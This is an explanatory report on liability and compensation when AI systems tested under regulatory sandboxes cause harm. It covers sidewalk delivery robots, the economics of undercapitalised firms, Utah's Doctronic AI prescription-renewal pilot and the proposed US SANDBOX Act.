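# Who pays when an AI system tested under a temporary legal exemption causes harm

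## How injured people normally get paid, and what an exemption changes

A temporary legal exemption lets a firm operate for a limited time without meeting a rule that would otherwise apply. Governments grant exemptions for tests of artificial intelligence (AI) because many existing rules were written for human drivers, doctors or advisers, and because regulators want to see how a new system works before they write permanent rules for it. Many exemptions come through a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a regulator supervises time-limited tests of new products. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority launched the first sandbox in 2015, for financial products. *Who Foots the Bill?*, Tran's 2025 paper on compensation for sandbox injuries, lists the EU, China, Japan and Singapore among the places that have since adopted sandboxes for AI or other new technology. If a test hurts someone, ordinary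 law usually determines whether the firm, its insurer, the state or the injured person bears the cost.

One such test is in Chicago, where two companies, Coco and Serve Robotics, run food delivery robots on the sidewalks under a city pilot programme. CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* reports that a resident, Anthony Jonas, stumbled over a robot and needed stitches after its visibility flag struck his eyelid. He told the broadcaster that he was seeking legal action. The city had allowed the robots under an "emerging business permit". *License and Consumer Protection committee to consider renewal of permit* (McDevitt, 2025) explains that this permit lets a business that no existing licence covers operate on an "experimental basis". The city code reserves it for activities that present potential risks to public health, safety and welfare,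 so Chicago had recognised in advance that somebody might get hurt.

Such a case has four parties. The developer builds the system and often runs the test as well. The regulator permits the test and sets its terms. A trial participant has agreed to take part or to use the system, like the customer who orders dinner by robot. A bystander, like Jonas on the sidewalk, never agreed to anything. A lawyer for a cyclist hurt by a robot in Jersey City called residents "unwitting subjects", in Miami Herald's *Bicyclist to Sue After Crash With Robot That Allegedly Tried to Flee* (2026). In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell points out that customers who know a product is risky will pay less for it, which gives the seller a reason to make it safer. Bystanders aren't customers and can't apply that pressure, so Shavell sees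 a much stronger case for compulsory insurance where a firm endangers strangers.

### The routes to payment

The simplest way for an injured person to get compensation is through a contract, if they have one. A trial participant may have accepted terms that promise compensation, but terms can also leave the participant to bear the loss. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves the losses of its AI agent with the client. A bystander, such as a pedestrian who trips over a robot, normally has no contract with the operator and so cannot claim this way.

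A bystander therefore usually starts with a negligence claim, which requires proving that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Someone in Jonas's position might have to show that a careful operator would have kept the robot away from a blind corner, or slowed it there, and that doing so would have prevented the fall.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm it caused, however careful it was. The usual version for manufactured goods is strict product liability, under which the injured person must still show that the product was defective. The EU has just rewritten its product liability rules. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, Directive 2024/2853 applies to products "placed on the market or put into service" after 9 December 2026. A firm that sells an AI agent under its own brand will then be strictly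 liable for harm to people, but not, ActuIA stresses, for money the agent loses. These rules are hard to apply to a prototype on trial, because its developer may never have sold it to anyone.

Either the firm's insurance or the injured person's own may pay. The firm's liability insurance pays what the firm owes, so the injured person must still establish the claim. The injured person's health or disability policy pays without any finding against the firm, up to the limits of the coverage they bought. A few activities, of which vaccination is the best-known example, also have a public fund that offers no-fault compensation, which pays eligible injured people without requiring proof that anyone was careless or made a defective product.

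Sometimes a firm pays voluntarily. After one of its robots crashed into the glass of a Chicago bus stop in March 2026, Serve said it would cover the repair, according to the Miami Herald story. It is easy to establish who owns a broken pane and how much it costs to replace. The Jersey City cyclist, Conor Shannon, had a concussion, a broken clavicle and missed days of work, and more than six months later he was still preparing to sue. An injured person who can't get compensation by any route bears the loss.

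### Responsibility, proof and money

Tran finds that most sandboxes leave participating firms liable for harm to third parties. Saudi Arabia's programme for emerging technology, for instance, keeps firms liable for damage to customers, while Brazil's programme calls for a compensation mechanism but does not make clear whether the firm, the state or both must fund it. Keeping firms liable is useful, but it settles only who is legally responsible. A claim can still fail if the victim cannot prove the case or the responsible party cannot pay.

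Legal responsibility is already less settled than the assurance suggests. A robot may have a manufacturer, a software supplier, an operator and a remote human pilot. In *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked how such parties should share responsibility for AI harm and left the answer to courts, agencies and legislatures. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability and then withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how incidents with AI agents have since revived the argument, including over harm during testing and before release. In October 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that EU lawmakers were split over whether to bring such rules back.

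Regulators tend to protect themselves from the cost of legal claims. According to San Francisco Public Works' *Autonomous Delivery Devices on Sidewalks*, the city's 2018 ordinance on testing sidewalk robots requires each permit holder to indemnify the city, that is, to cover any legal claims against it that arise from the test. This protects the city's budget but gives an injured pedestrian no new right to payment, and suing a public body is difficult in its own ways.

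Proof is hard mainly because the firm holds the evidence. On 26 October 2026, a Starship Technologies delivery robot in Tallinn entered a crossing against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, the bus hit the robot, and up to nine passengers were hurt. The city's transport company alleged that the robot left the scene before the police came. Starship replied, citing its own telemetry, that the robot had been moved to a safe spot by the road and had stayed there for several minutes, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. A passenger who fell in the bus has no comparable data. Shannon's lawyer expects to learn what the Jersey City robot's developer knew about its safety only through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over documents.

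Before that stage, an outsider may not know whether an accident was isolated or one of many. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) observed that the few known problems with delivery robots have come to light only through lawsuits and residents who collect reports themselves. The incident form on the Chicago petition has drawn more than 1,000 entries. Chicago requires the companies to report injuries to the city, but the petitioners are still asking the city to publish its safety data. On paper, San Francisco's ordinance went further by requiring monthly disclosure of location data, photographs, malfunctions and collisions, but this information also went to the city rather than to injured people.

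A claimant must show that someone failed to take care and that this failure caused the injury. Tran stresses that software makes this harder, because even the developer may be unable to explain why a complex model produced a particular output. Fault and causation are easier to show when a robot runs a red light. Someone wrongly turned down for a job by an AI system may never learn that one was involved, a barrier NTIA also noted. Claims also take time. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), published in July, covers a suit by a parking attendant who alleges that a Starship robot knocked her down in the autumn of 2023.

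On its permit form, San Francisco Public Works (2025) asks for general liability coverage of at least $1 million per occurrence, which is ample for stitches and probably for a broken collarbone. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 1982, proposed a minimum of $100,000 for all of an operator's robots combined, an amount that one serious head injury could exhaust.

### Four things an exemption can do

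The term "sandbox" covers exemptions that affect these claims in different ways. A regulator may waive a rule outright, so the firm has no duty to follow it during the test. This can weaken a negligence claim, because claimants often rely on a broken rule as evidence of carelessness.

Perhaps more often, the regulator replaces the rule with agreed conditions. San Francisco banned delivery robots from its sidewalks, then allowed tests with a top speed of three miles an hour, a human operator within 30 feet, no more than three robots per permit, and a limit of 180 days before the firm had to ask for an extension. Chicago's permit is another example. Conditions like these can help an injured person, because a robot going five miles an hour would clearly breach a three-mile-an-hour limit.

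The regulator may instead promise not to enforce the rule, for example in a letter to the firm. The promise binds the regulator and removes the threat of a fine, but the rule stays in force. The injured person was not a party to the promise and can in principle still cite the rule in court. How a judge will treat conduct that the regulator openly tolerated is harder to predict.

Finally, the legislature may bar private lawsuits. The injured person then loses the claim itself, even with strong evidence against a firm that could afford to pay, and any payment depends on what the legislature has provided instead.

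Most AI exemption programmes waive, replace or decline to enforce a rule, but do not restrict private lawsuits. For example, Chicago's permit has not protected the robot delivery companies Coco and Serve from lawsuits. Two class actions allege that they illegally collected biometric information from the public (CBS News, *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*, 2026).

### When the firm cannot pay

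Preserving the right to sue does victims little good if the defendant is small and the harm is large. Suppose a firm with $3 million in assets runs a trial with a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that does $50 million of harm. The expected harm, the probability multiplied by the loss, is $50,000. The firm cannot lose more than it has, so it bears at most $3,000 of that (a thousandth of $3 million). If the firm also has $5 million of liability insurance, the insurer bears another $5,000, and the victims bear the remaining $42,000. If the accident happens, the victims recover $8 million of their $50 million loss, or 16%.

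That assumes they win. If the evidence gives them only an even chance, firm and insurer bear $4,000 and the victims $46,000.

A developer whose assets and insurance are smaller than the harm it could cause is undercapitalised, or "judgment proof" in the older term economists use. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) models how such a firm behaves. Let *x* be the cost of the care it takes, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *h* the harm. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Under strict liability, a risk-neutral firm with assets *y* smaller than *h* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead, because it can lose no more than *y*. It stops adding precautions once another dollar of care would reduce its own expected loss by less than a dollar, which is too early because the full harm is *h*. The firm in the example takes into account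 only six cents of every dollar of harm.

Suppose it can buy a safeguard for $2,000 that halves the chance of the accident. The safeguard prevents $25,000 of expected harm, so from society's side the purchase is obvious. Whether the firm makes it depends on the liability rule and on the insurer:

| The firm's position | What the safeguard saves the firm | Worth $2,000 to the firm? |
|---|---|---|
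| Can pay the full $50m; strict liability | $25,000 | Yes |
| $3m in assets, no insurance; strict liability | $1,500 | No |
| $3m in assets, $5m of cover, insurer sees the safeguard and cuts the premium; strict liability | About $4,000 | Yes |
| $3m in assets, $5m of cover, insurer cannot see the safeguard; strict liability | Just under $1,500 | No |
| $3m in assets, no insurance; negligence, with the safeguard counting as reasonable care | $3,000 | Yes |

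Negligence does better here than strict liability without insurance because, as Shavell explains, a firm that takes reasonable care escapes liability altogether. The safeguard therefore saves the firm the whole $3,000, whereas under strict liability it would save only half. But this works only if the standard of care is clear and the victim can prove the breach. If an exemption makes the standard so unclear that a claim against the careless firm succeeds only half the time, the saving drops to $1,500 and the firm no longer buys the safeguard.

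Insurance encourages care when the insurer can see what precautions the firm takes and set the premium accordingly. An insurer can easily verify that a human minder stays within 30 feet of a robot, but the quality of a model's training and testing is probably much harder to check. If the insurer can't judge that quality, it will charge careful and careless developers the same premium. Insurance can then weaken the firm's incentive to prevent smaller accidents, because a $4 million accident that would otherwise cost this firm everything it has would cost it nothing beyond the premium. Such a firm also has little reason to buy the policy voluntarily. It would pay $5,000 a trial for cover that, after the $50 million accident, would go entirely to the victims and leave the firm just as bankrupt, which is why permits include insurance conditions.

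Besides taking too little care, a firm may run a trial that should not take place. Suppose the trial is worth $20,000 to the firm and the expected harm is $50,000. The firm will still go ahead, because its own expected cost is only $3,000, or $8,000 if it must insure. Requiring $50 million in assets would stop it, but would also stop a firm whose trial was worth $200,000 and which could easily have paid for the expected harm. For this reason, Shavell finds that the best minimum-asset requirement is always below the full harm.

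One remedy Shavell lists is for the state to require precautions as a condition of operating when liability gives a poor firm too little reason to be careful. Safety regulation is therefore most useful for firms that lawsuits can't adequately deter. If the state waives a safety rule for a small start-up and says it "remains liable", the start-up is left with only the weaker of the two restraints. Replacing the rule with conditions, as San Francisco did, avoids much of this problem.

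### Deterrence and compensation

A liability rule can make firms careful and still leave injured people to bear most of the harm. In the example, a firm facing negligence liability buys the safeguard, which reduces the expected harm to $25,000. Because a careful firm owes nothing under negligence, the victims bear all of that $25,000. Under strict liability with an observant insurer, the firm also buys the safeguard, but the firm and insurer pay only $4,000 of the remaining harm, and the victims bear the other $21,000.

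A public fund could pay every victim in full, but if taxpayers financed it and it replaced lawsuits, the firm would save nothing by buying the safeguard. Shavell suspects that legislatures require insurance mainly because they want victims to be compensated. He considers the legal system an unusually expensive way to do that, however, and prefers to justify the requirement by its effect on behaviour. Putting compensation second seems rather cold towards an injured pedestrian, but Shavell's reasoning does imply that compensating victims and encouraging precautions may need separate policies.

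Most US states have long required drivers to carry liability insurance, and some also keep a fund for people injured by a driver who cannot pay the judgment. Shavell notes that car insurers contribute to the fund in New Jersey. This puts some of the cost back on motoring as a whole, but none on the driver who could not pay.

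## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system built by Doctronic, a health technology company, could renew prescriptions for patients in the state. Utah has published its contract with the firm, so readers can trace who would pay for a mistake. Patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic promises to cover claims against the regulators who signed the contract. The contract as signed does not require the firm to carry insurance.

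The trial is part of Utah's Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory, a regulatory sandbox open to any industry. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) set up the sandbox and lets a new Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a firm and the agency whose rule would block the firm's AI system. The firm may then use the system despite the rule, at first for up to 12 months. The firm must show that it has "sufficient financial resources to meet obligations during testing", but the Act does not specify an amount. Before Doctronic, according to National Law Review, the office signed agreements for ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and for Dentacor, which helps to diagnose dental conditions.

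Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for medicines that patients already take. A patient proves her identity online and photographs the medicine's label. The system checks the label against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It then either sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list of eligible drugs had 192 entries, including vitamin D and blood thinners. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

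State and federal law do not ordinarily let software handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### What the contract waives and what it preserves

The published contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, the office, Doctronic and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025.

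Section 15 contains the exemption, which permits Doctronic to authorise renewals. The division, which licenses and disciplines Utah's health professionals, also promises not to take action against the firm for unlawful conduct, which includes practising without a licence. The promise covers only renewals and lapses if Doctronic breaks the agreement. Some of the state's telehealth rules still apply in modified form, and the software can meet them by following Doctronic's own safety plan.

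The division makes a similar promise to the physician named on the prescription. Every renewal goes out under the licence of a human doctor, whom the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the "prescriber of record". Section 15 protects that doctor from discipline for relying on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber", provided the doctor does not deal directly with a patient or another health care provider. But Doctronic must also give pharmacists a way to reach its physicians, so on a literal reading, a doctor who takes a pharmacist's call about a renewal could lose the protection. A doctor who reviews a renewal before it goes out is also doing more than "being the named prescriber", so the division could presumably still discipline a careless reviewer. The FAQ tells patients that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched",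 which is hard to reconcile with section 15.

The protection limits only the division's own powers. Sections 4 and 6 preserve every legal remedy that a harmed user, a third party or the rest of the state government would otherwise have against Doctronic. A third party could be a driver whose car is hit by a patient drowsy from a renewed muscle relaxant. These clauses preserve any claim the driver would already have but do not create a new one.

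Doctronic's own terms of service were a bigger threat to patients' claims. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reviewed them in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May and found a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months for the fees to exceed $200. Sections 4 and 6 did not clearly override these terms, because they only prevent the agreement with the state from limiting remedies, and the terms are a separate contract between the company and its users.

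After the pilot had been open to patients for four months, the office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver, and removing the cap and the denial of a doctor–patient relationship for AI renewals. A court might well have refused to enforce such terms against an injured patient, but she would have had to litigate the point first, and a lawyer would have had to consider that when deciding whether to take the case. The FAQ now describes a contractual ban on "broadly disclaiming" liability for medical harm, which may still allow narrower disclaimers.

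Under section 8, Doctronic agrees to hold the office and the division harmless from claims arising from its work under the exemption. The statute in force at the signing, which FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation agreements* (2025) reproduces, already provided that the state "shall not be responsible" for losses arising from a firm's involvement in the laboratory. The statute gives the state a defence against the injured person whatever Doctronic's finances, while the indemnity protects the regulators only to the extent that the firm can pay. If anyone sued the regulators, the regulators' legal costs would come out of the same assets that patients need for compensation.

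The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since 6 May, widen the state's protection to cover losses from anything a firm does in accordance with its agreement. They also delete "when restitution to users may be required" from the statute's definition of mitigation. The office can still include restitution among an agreement's other conditions, though it did not do so for Doctronic even under the old wording. Perhaps to compensate the public, the amendments also increase supervision by requiring the office to audit each firm regularly while its agreement is in force.

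### How the test works

The agreement sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every renewal afterwards. From then on, they check a monthly sample of 5 to 10% of renewals.

These numbers are small for a drug safety test. If the reviewers find no dangerous renewal among the first 250, they still can't confidently rule out a dangerous error rate just below 1.2%, because a system with a 1.2% rate would have about a 5% chance of producing the same result. A clean record over all 1,250 would lower that limit to about 0.24%, or 240 dangerous renewals in every 100,000. Both limits assume that the reviewers catch every error.

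The original plan also counted renewals of all drugs together toward the first 250. Only five of the 192 drugs are in the class that prevents blood clots, where a mistake can cause serious bleeding. If patients had requested all the drugs equally often, the first 250 renewals would have included six or seven from that class. The office later fixed this. According to the FAQ, each medication group now moves to the second phase only after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. If the groups match the nine classes in the drug list, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 renewals in advance instead of about 250.

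The phases also affect what an injured patient can prove. If a physician reviews a renewal and disagrees with it, the patient's lawyer can demand that second medical opinion, dated close to the event, in a lawsuit. Under monthly sampling, at least nine in ten renewals have no second opinion unless someone complains or escalates the case.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the trial in a letter of 20 April 2026, writing that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill calls for a fresh look at doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who skip this can stay on an outdated treatment for years. It recommended suspending the programme immediately.

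The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the two directors who had signed the agreement noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and suggested that the members should have acted in a public meeting. Their main argument was that the pilot already met the standard of care, because a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. This was a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it applies only to the first phase. The board's objection to renewals without a doctor's assessment applies most strongly to the later phases, which are the main purpose of the trial.

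The reviewing physicians sometimes disagreed with the system. In an update about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* described the reported disagreements as ranging from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", but did not specify how many there were. Doctronic supplied that analysis itself, using a published rating scale.

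### The malpractice policy

Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Malpractice insurance usually pays claims that patients bring against a doctor or clinic. A policy that also covers the software could pay for a harmful renewal that no doctor saw, which matters because some insurers are excluding AI from their ordinary policies.

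How much this protects patients depends on the insurer, the limit and the exclusions, none of which appear in the agreement or the FAQ. A limit of $1 million per claim would cover many injuries from a wrong renewal, but if that limit applied to all claims in a year, one software fault that affected many patients could exhaust it. If the policy excludes unapproved uses, it might not cover harm from a renewal of a drug outside the agreed list. Many malpractice policies also cover only claims made while the policy is in force, and a patient harmed late in a 12-month pilot might not sue until a year or two after it ends. Her claim might not be covered unless the firm had renewed the policy or bought an extension for late claims.

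The agreement that Doctronic signed has no insurance clause. Section 6 requires only that the firm have the "financial resources" to use its technology responsibly. According to the public FAQ, however, the office's agreements require each company to carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI, or to insure itself, before enrolling any patients. The FAQ's list of changes to Doctronic's contract does not include insurance. The office may have imposed the requirement separately, since section 6 lets it prescribe further safeguards. If so, publishing that document would be useful.

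The option to self-insure weakens the requirement considerably. A firm that insures itself pays claims out of its own money. This can be safe for a large hospital group with a dedicated reserve, but for an undercapitalised developer it may amount to having no insurance. The FAQ mentions no minimum reserve, so the firm in the earlier example, with $3 million in assets and a possible $50 million accident, could call itself self-insured.

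### One harmful renewal

Suppose a patient takes apixaban, a blood thinner on Doctronic's list. She has recently started taking ibuprofen for back pain, and this raises her risk of bleeding. The system renews the apixaban for 90 days, she has a serious stomach bleed, and her hospital bills and lost earnings come to $400,000.

In the first phase, a physician working for Doctronic would have approved the renewal. The patient could bring an ordinary malpractice claim, arguing that a competent doctor would have asked about ibuprofen and stopped or changed the prescription. If she won, the physician's insurer would normally pay. Doctronic might also be liable as the physician's employer, although that is less certain if the physician is a contractor.

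In a later phase, no doctor would have seen the renewal before it went out, so she would mainly have to sue Doctronic for what its software did. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts have not settled whether the company behind such a system has the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor, mostly because the question has not come before them. According to TechTarget, Mello had also criticised the Utah contract in *JAMA Health Forum* as murky about Doctronic's accountability for injuries.

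The patient could argue that the software must meet the standard of a reasonable physician. In its proposal, which is part of the contract, Doctronic promises an assessment that "mirrors" a licensed physician's decision-making. The office's May memorandum also supports her argument, because it describes Doctronic as in effect exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. A court would not have to accept that description, but it would be awkward for Doctronic to dispute it, since it came from the regulator that granted its exemption.

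She could instead bring an ordinary negligence claim over how the firm designed, tested or monitored the system. That would avoid the question of whether software can commit malpractice, but it would require much more technical evidence, and she would probably need an expert to explain what a careful developer would have done differently. For a product liability claim, she would first have to persuade the court to treat the software as a product.

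Doctronic's best defence may come from the same memorandum. To justify letting the pilot continue without full access to patients' medical records, the office pointed out that ordinary renewals are often based on limited information too. Busy clinics approve refills from a queue, and pharmacists can issue emergency refills from the dispensing history alone. If the patient's own clinic would have renewed the apixaban without asking about ibuprofen, Doctronic can argue that it met the usual standard, or that its mistake made no difference. But the office also conceded that an emergency doctor or a local pharmacist sees the patient in person, and that missing information matters most for chronic illness, which Doctronic's system handles.

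A specific condition would make her case much easier. The memorandum proposed that the system ask, before each apixaban renewal, about bleeding, recent or planned procedures, and drugs such as ibuprofen, and refer any "yes" to a physician. It also proposed a first fill of only 30 days and a physician visit at around day 90. If those safeguards applied to her renewal and the system did not ask about such drugs, she could point to a clear breach. If it asked and she forgot to mention the ibuprofen, Doctronic would blame her for at least part of the harm.

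She would need the record of the conversation to know which of these happened. The agreement exempts the software from the telehealth rule that providers must keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. But Doctronic promises to log every decision point for review, and privacy law, which still applies, may give her access to some of the data. Otherwise her lawyer would have to obtain the log through discovery, like the lawyer for the cyclist in Jersey City.

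The division has promised not to discipline the physician named on a renewal merely for agreeing to be named, but the patient can still sue. To win, she would have to show that the doctor was careless, even though the doctor may never have heard of her. She could argue that it is careless to sign for renewals one does not read, or that the doctor approved a bad protocol. The FAQ supports the second argument because it says physicians approve refills either directly or through a protocol they set for the AI. A doctor considering this job should want written confirmation that a malpractice policy covers prescriptions issued this way.

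The pharmacist who dispensed the drug is another possible defendant. Doctronic must label its renewals as AI-generated, and pharmacists can refer any of them to a physician. If the pharmacy's records showed a conflicting prescription, the patient could argue that the pharmacist should have caught the conflict. Ibuprofen bought at a supermarket would not appear in those records. A patient who sued the state would face the statutory protection and the general difficulty of suing regulators.

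If Doctronic went bankrupt before paying, the patient's compensation would come mainly from its malpractice policy, because a liability insurer usually still has to pay covered claims. She could recover the full $400,000 if the policy covered that much. If the firm had self-insured without setting money aside in a protected reserve, she would join its other unsecured creditors. Her lawyer would then focus more on claims against the named physician and the pharmacy, who may be the only defendants with insurance. A doctor whom Doctronic hired mainly to satisfy a signature requirement could end up paying what the firm owes her.

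Utah has no public fund for people harmed in the laboratory. The patient's health insurance would pay for much of her treatment and might seek reimbursement from any settlement. She would bear any lost earnings or other losses that neither a defendant nor an insurer covered.

### The pilot after a year, and its successors

No public account of the trial describes a seriously injured patient. In its update about three months after launch, the office wrote that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, although outside testers had found ways to exploit the system. Physicians were reviewing every renewal at that stage, so the lack of reported incidents is evidence mainly about the AI and physicians working together, and does not show how often patients would be hurt without physician review.

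The original 12-month term ran until late October 2026. By then the amended law allowed up to two extensions of 12 months each, instead of one. The FAQ describes any continuation as the office's decision but doesn't report the outcome. Claims over earlier prescription renewals survive whether the trial ended or was extended. When the agreement ends, Doctronic has 30 days to give the office a written report on any harm to users, complaints and lawsuits. If the trial ended in October, the report was due in late November, and the public may be able to request it under Utah's records law.

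Utah has approved more pilots. In mid-March 2026, it signed an agreement with Legion Health for renewals of psychiatric medicines, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. August AI also has a refill pilot, and Expect Fitness may use AI to assess patients and deliver physical therapy exercises. In October, KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reported that Utah had opened the first state-regulated path for AI to issue initial prescriptions, for acne. Nolla Health runs that pilot.

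The newer agreements set clearer tests for reducing human review:

| Pilot | What the AI may do | Review before a prescription goes out | Test for moving to later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common medicines | Originally the first 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions in each medication group | The office's approval; the signed agreement lists measures but no pass mark |
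| Legion Health | Renew certain psychiatric medicines | First 250 requests | More than 98% agreement with physicians |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams or gels | Every prescription in the first stage, by two physicians | At least 95% agreement and no missed safety stop over hundreds of cases |

Legion must then reach more than 99% agreement over its next 1,000 requests before moving to monthly sampling, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The acne pilot allows more disagreement, but a wrong acne cream is usually easier to correct than a wrong psychiatric prescription.

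The new pilots follow the same basic compensation plan as Doctronic's. The state forgoes some enforcement, patients keep their remedies, and the firm must insure or self-insure. The FAQ adds faster reporting for the acne and physical therapy pilots. A firm must tell the state of any severe adverse event within 24 hours, which also triggers a return to full physician review. This could prevent a second injury and would create a dated record of the first. However, the FAQ mentions no duty to tell other patients who received the same kind of renewal.

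There may also be more possible defendants. Bruce (2026) reported on 9 October, in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on to the experiment. If a health system's clinicians come to rely on one of these tools, an injured patient may be able to sue the health system, which has far more money than a start-up.

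## Waived rules and preserved lawsuits in US and British proposals

Utah could waive only its own rules for Doctronic, but a US Senate bill would let federal agencies waive theirs. The *SANDBOX Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced as S. 2750 on 10 September 2025, would have the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) run a sandbox for AI products across the federal government. Like Utah's agreement, the bill preserves an injured consumer's right to sue. But claimants often rely on safety rules to prove carelessness, and agencies could waive those rules.

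The bill has not become law. LegisLetter's *S. 2750* lists no action after the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, on the day he introduced it. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### What the SANDBOX Act would waive

A firm would send OSTP a list of the rules it wants lifted, and OSTP would forward the request to the agencies that enforce them. Almost any federal regulation would qualify, including one that Congress expressly ordered an agency to write. So would guidance documents and an agency's answers to frequently asked questions. Kraus (2026) points out in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* that the programme could not waive federal statutes or state laws.

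According to Kraus, the US Chamber of Commerce wants to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they refused someone credit, because some AI models are hard to explain. A waiver could remove the detailed regulation but not the basic duty to give reasons, which is set by statute in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

Each agency would have 90 days to approve or deny a request, with one possible extension of 30 days. If it missed the deadline, OSTP would presume that it had no objection and could proceed. The firm must sign an agreement with terms to mitigate any risk "described in the record of the agency decision", but an agency that does not respond produces no record. Read literally, the bill would then require no safeguards in the agreement. The head of the agency must still sign it and could presumably refuse to do so without safeguards, but the bill has no provision for resolving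 that dispute.

If an agency denies a request, the firm can appeal to OSTP, which may overrule the agency. OSTP can also propose a waiver for any firm that later signs up. Kraus notes that if an agency rejected such a proposal, OSTP would decide the appeal of its own proposal.

A waiver lasts two years and the firm can renew it four times, for a total of ten years. Many AI products would be obsolete well before then. OSTP must grant each renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the firm is breaking its agreement and cannot correct the problem. Utah's limit is three years, including both extensions.

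### What the bill leaves an injured person

The firm must publish a notice that it is "not immune from existing civil liability" for loss or damage its product causes. It must also report certain incidents to OSTP and the relevant agencies within 72 hours and keep all records directly related to its participation. An injured person could seek those records through discovery.

The bill requires firms to report within 72 hours harm to the health and safety of "a consumer", but it does not define the term. A pedestrian or another driver hit by a product is not obviously a consumer of it, so the firm may not have to report their injuries. Agencies must, however, consider bodily harm to anyone when they review an application before a trial starts.

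The clause that preserves lawsuits also refers only to consumers. A bystander's ordinary negligence claim should survive anyway, since it arises under state law, which the programme cannot waive. The clause protects consumers' claims for "actual damages or an equitable remedy", meaning compensation and court orders such as injunctions. It does not mention punitive damages or the fixed sums that some consumer laws allow without proof of loss.

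The bill pays little attention to financial losses. It defines a "risk of economic damage" as one likely to cause "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer". This covers a robot that breaks a shop window, but not an AI adviser that loses a pensioner's savings or a model that wrongly refuses someone a mortgage. An agency would have to weigh these losses only if the firm's conduct might also be unfair or deceptive. The reporting duty refers to "economic damage", which the bill doesn't define, so a court might read that duty more broadly. The definition doesn't stop the pensioner from suing, but it makes it less likely that anyone will have planned for her loss.

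The bill does not require insurance, a bond or restitution, although firms must report what they did to repair any harm to consumers. An applicant must describe any criminal convictions of its directors and senior managers, but need not show that it has any funds, so an undercapitalised developer could qualify. An agency that responds in time could make insurance a term of the agreement.

### How a waiver weakens a claim

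In many US states, breaking a safety rule is itself negligence (negligence per se) if the rule aims to protect people like the claimant from the kind of accident that happened. In other states, or for some kinds of rule, the breach is evidence of negligence that the jury can weigh. Either way, the claimant can much more easily show what a careful firm would have done, though she must still prove causation.

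A firm can't break a rule that no longer applies to it, so a waiver may remove this shortcut. It also lets the firm argue that a federal agency looked at the risk and accepted it. Courts generally treat compliance with official requirements as evidence of care, but not as conclusive evidence. Some states go further in product liability cases. Texas, for example, presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met mandatory federal safety standards, though the claimant can rebut this. It is unclear whether the terms of a sandbox agreement would count as such a standard.

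Defenders of waivers can reply that negligence law has never depended on regulators. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. No statute required the radios and most tug owners did not supply them, but the court still held the owner liable. A claimant today could likewise argue that a reasonable firm would have taken a precaution even if no rule required it.

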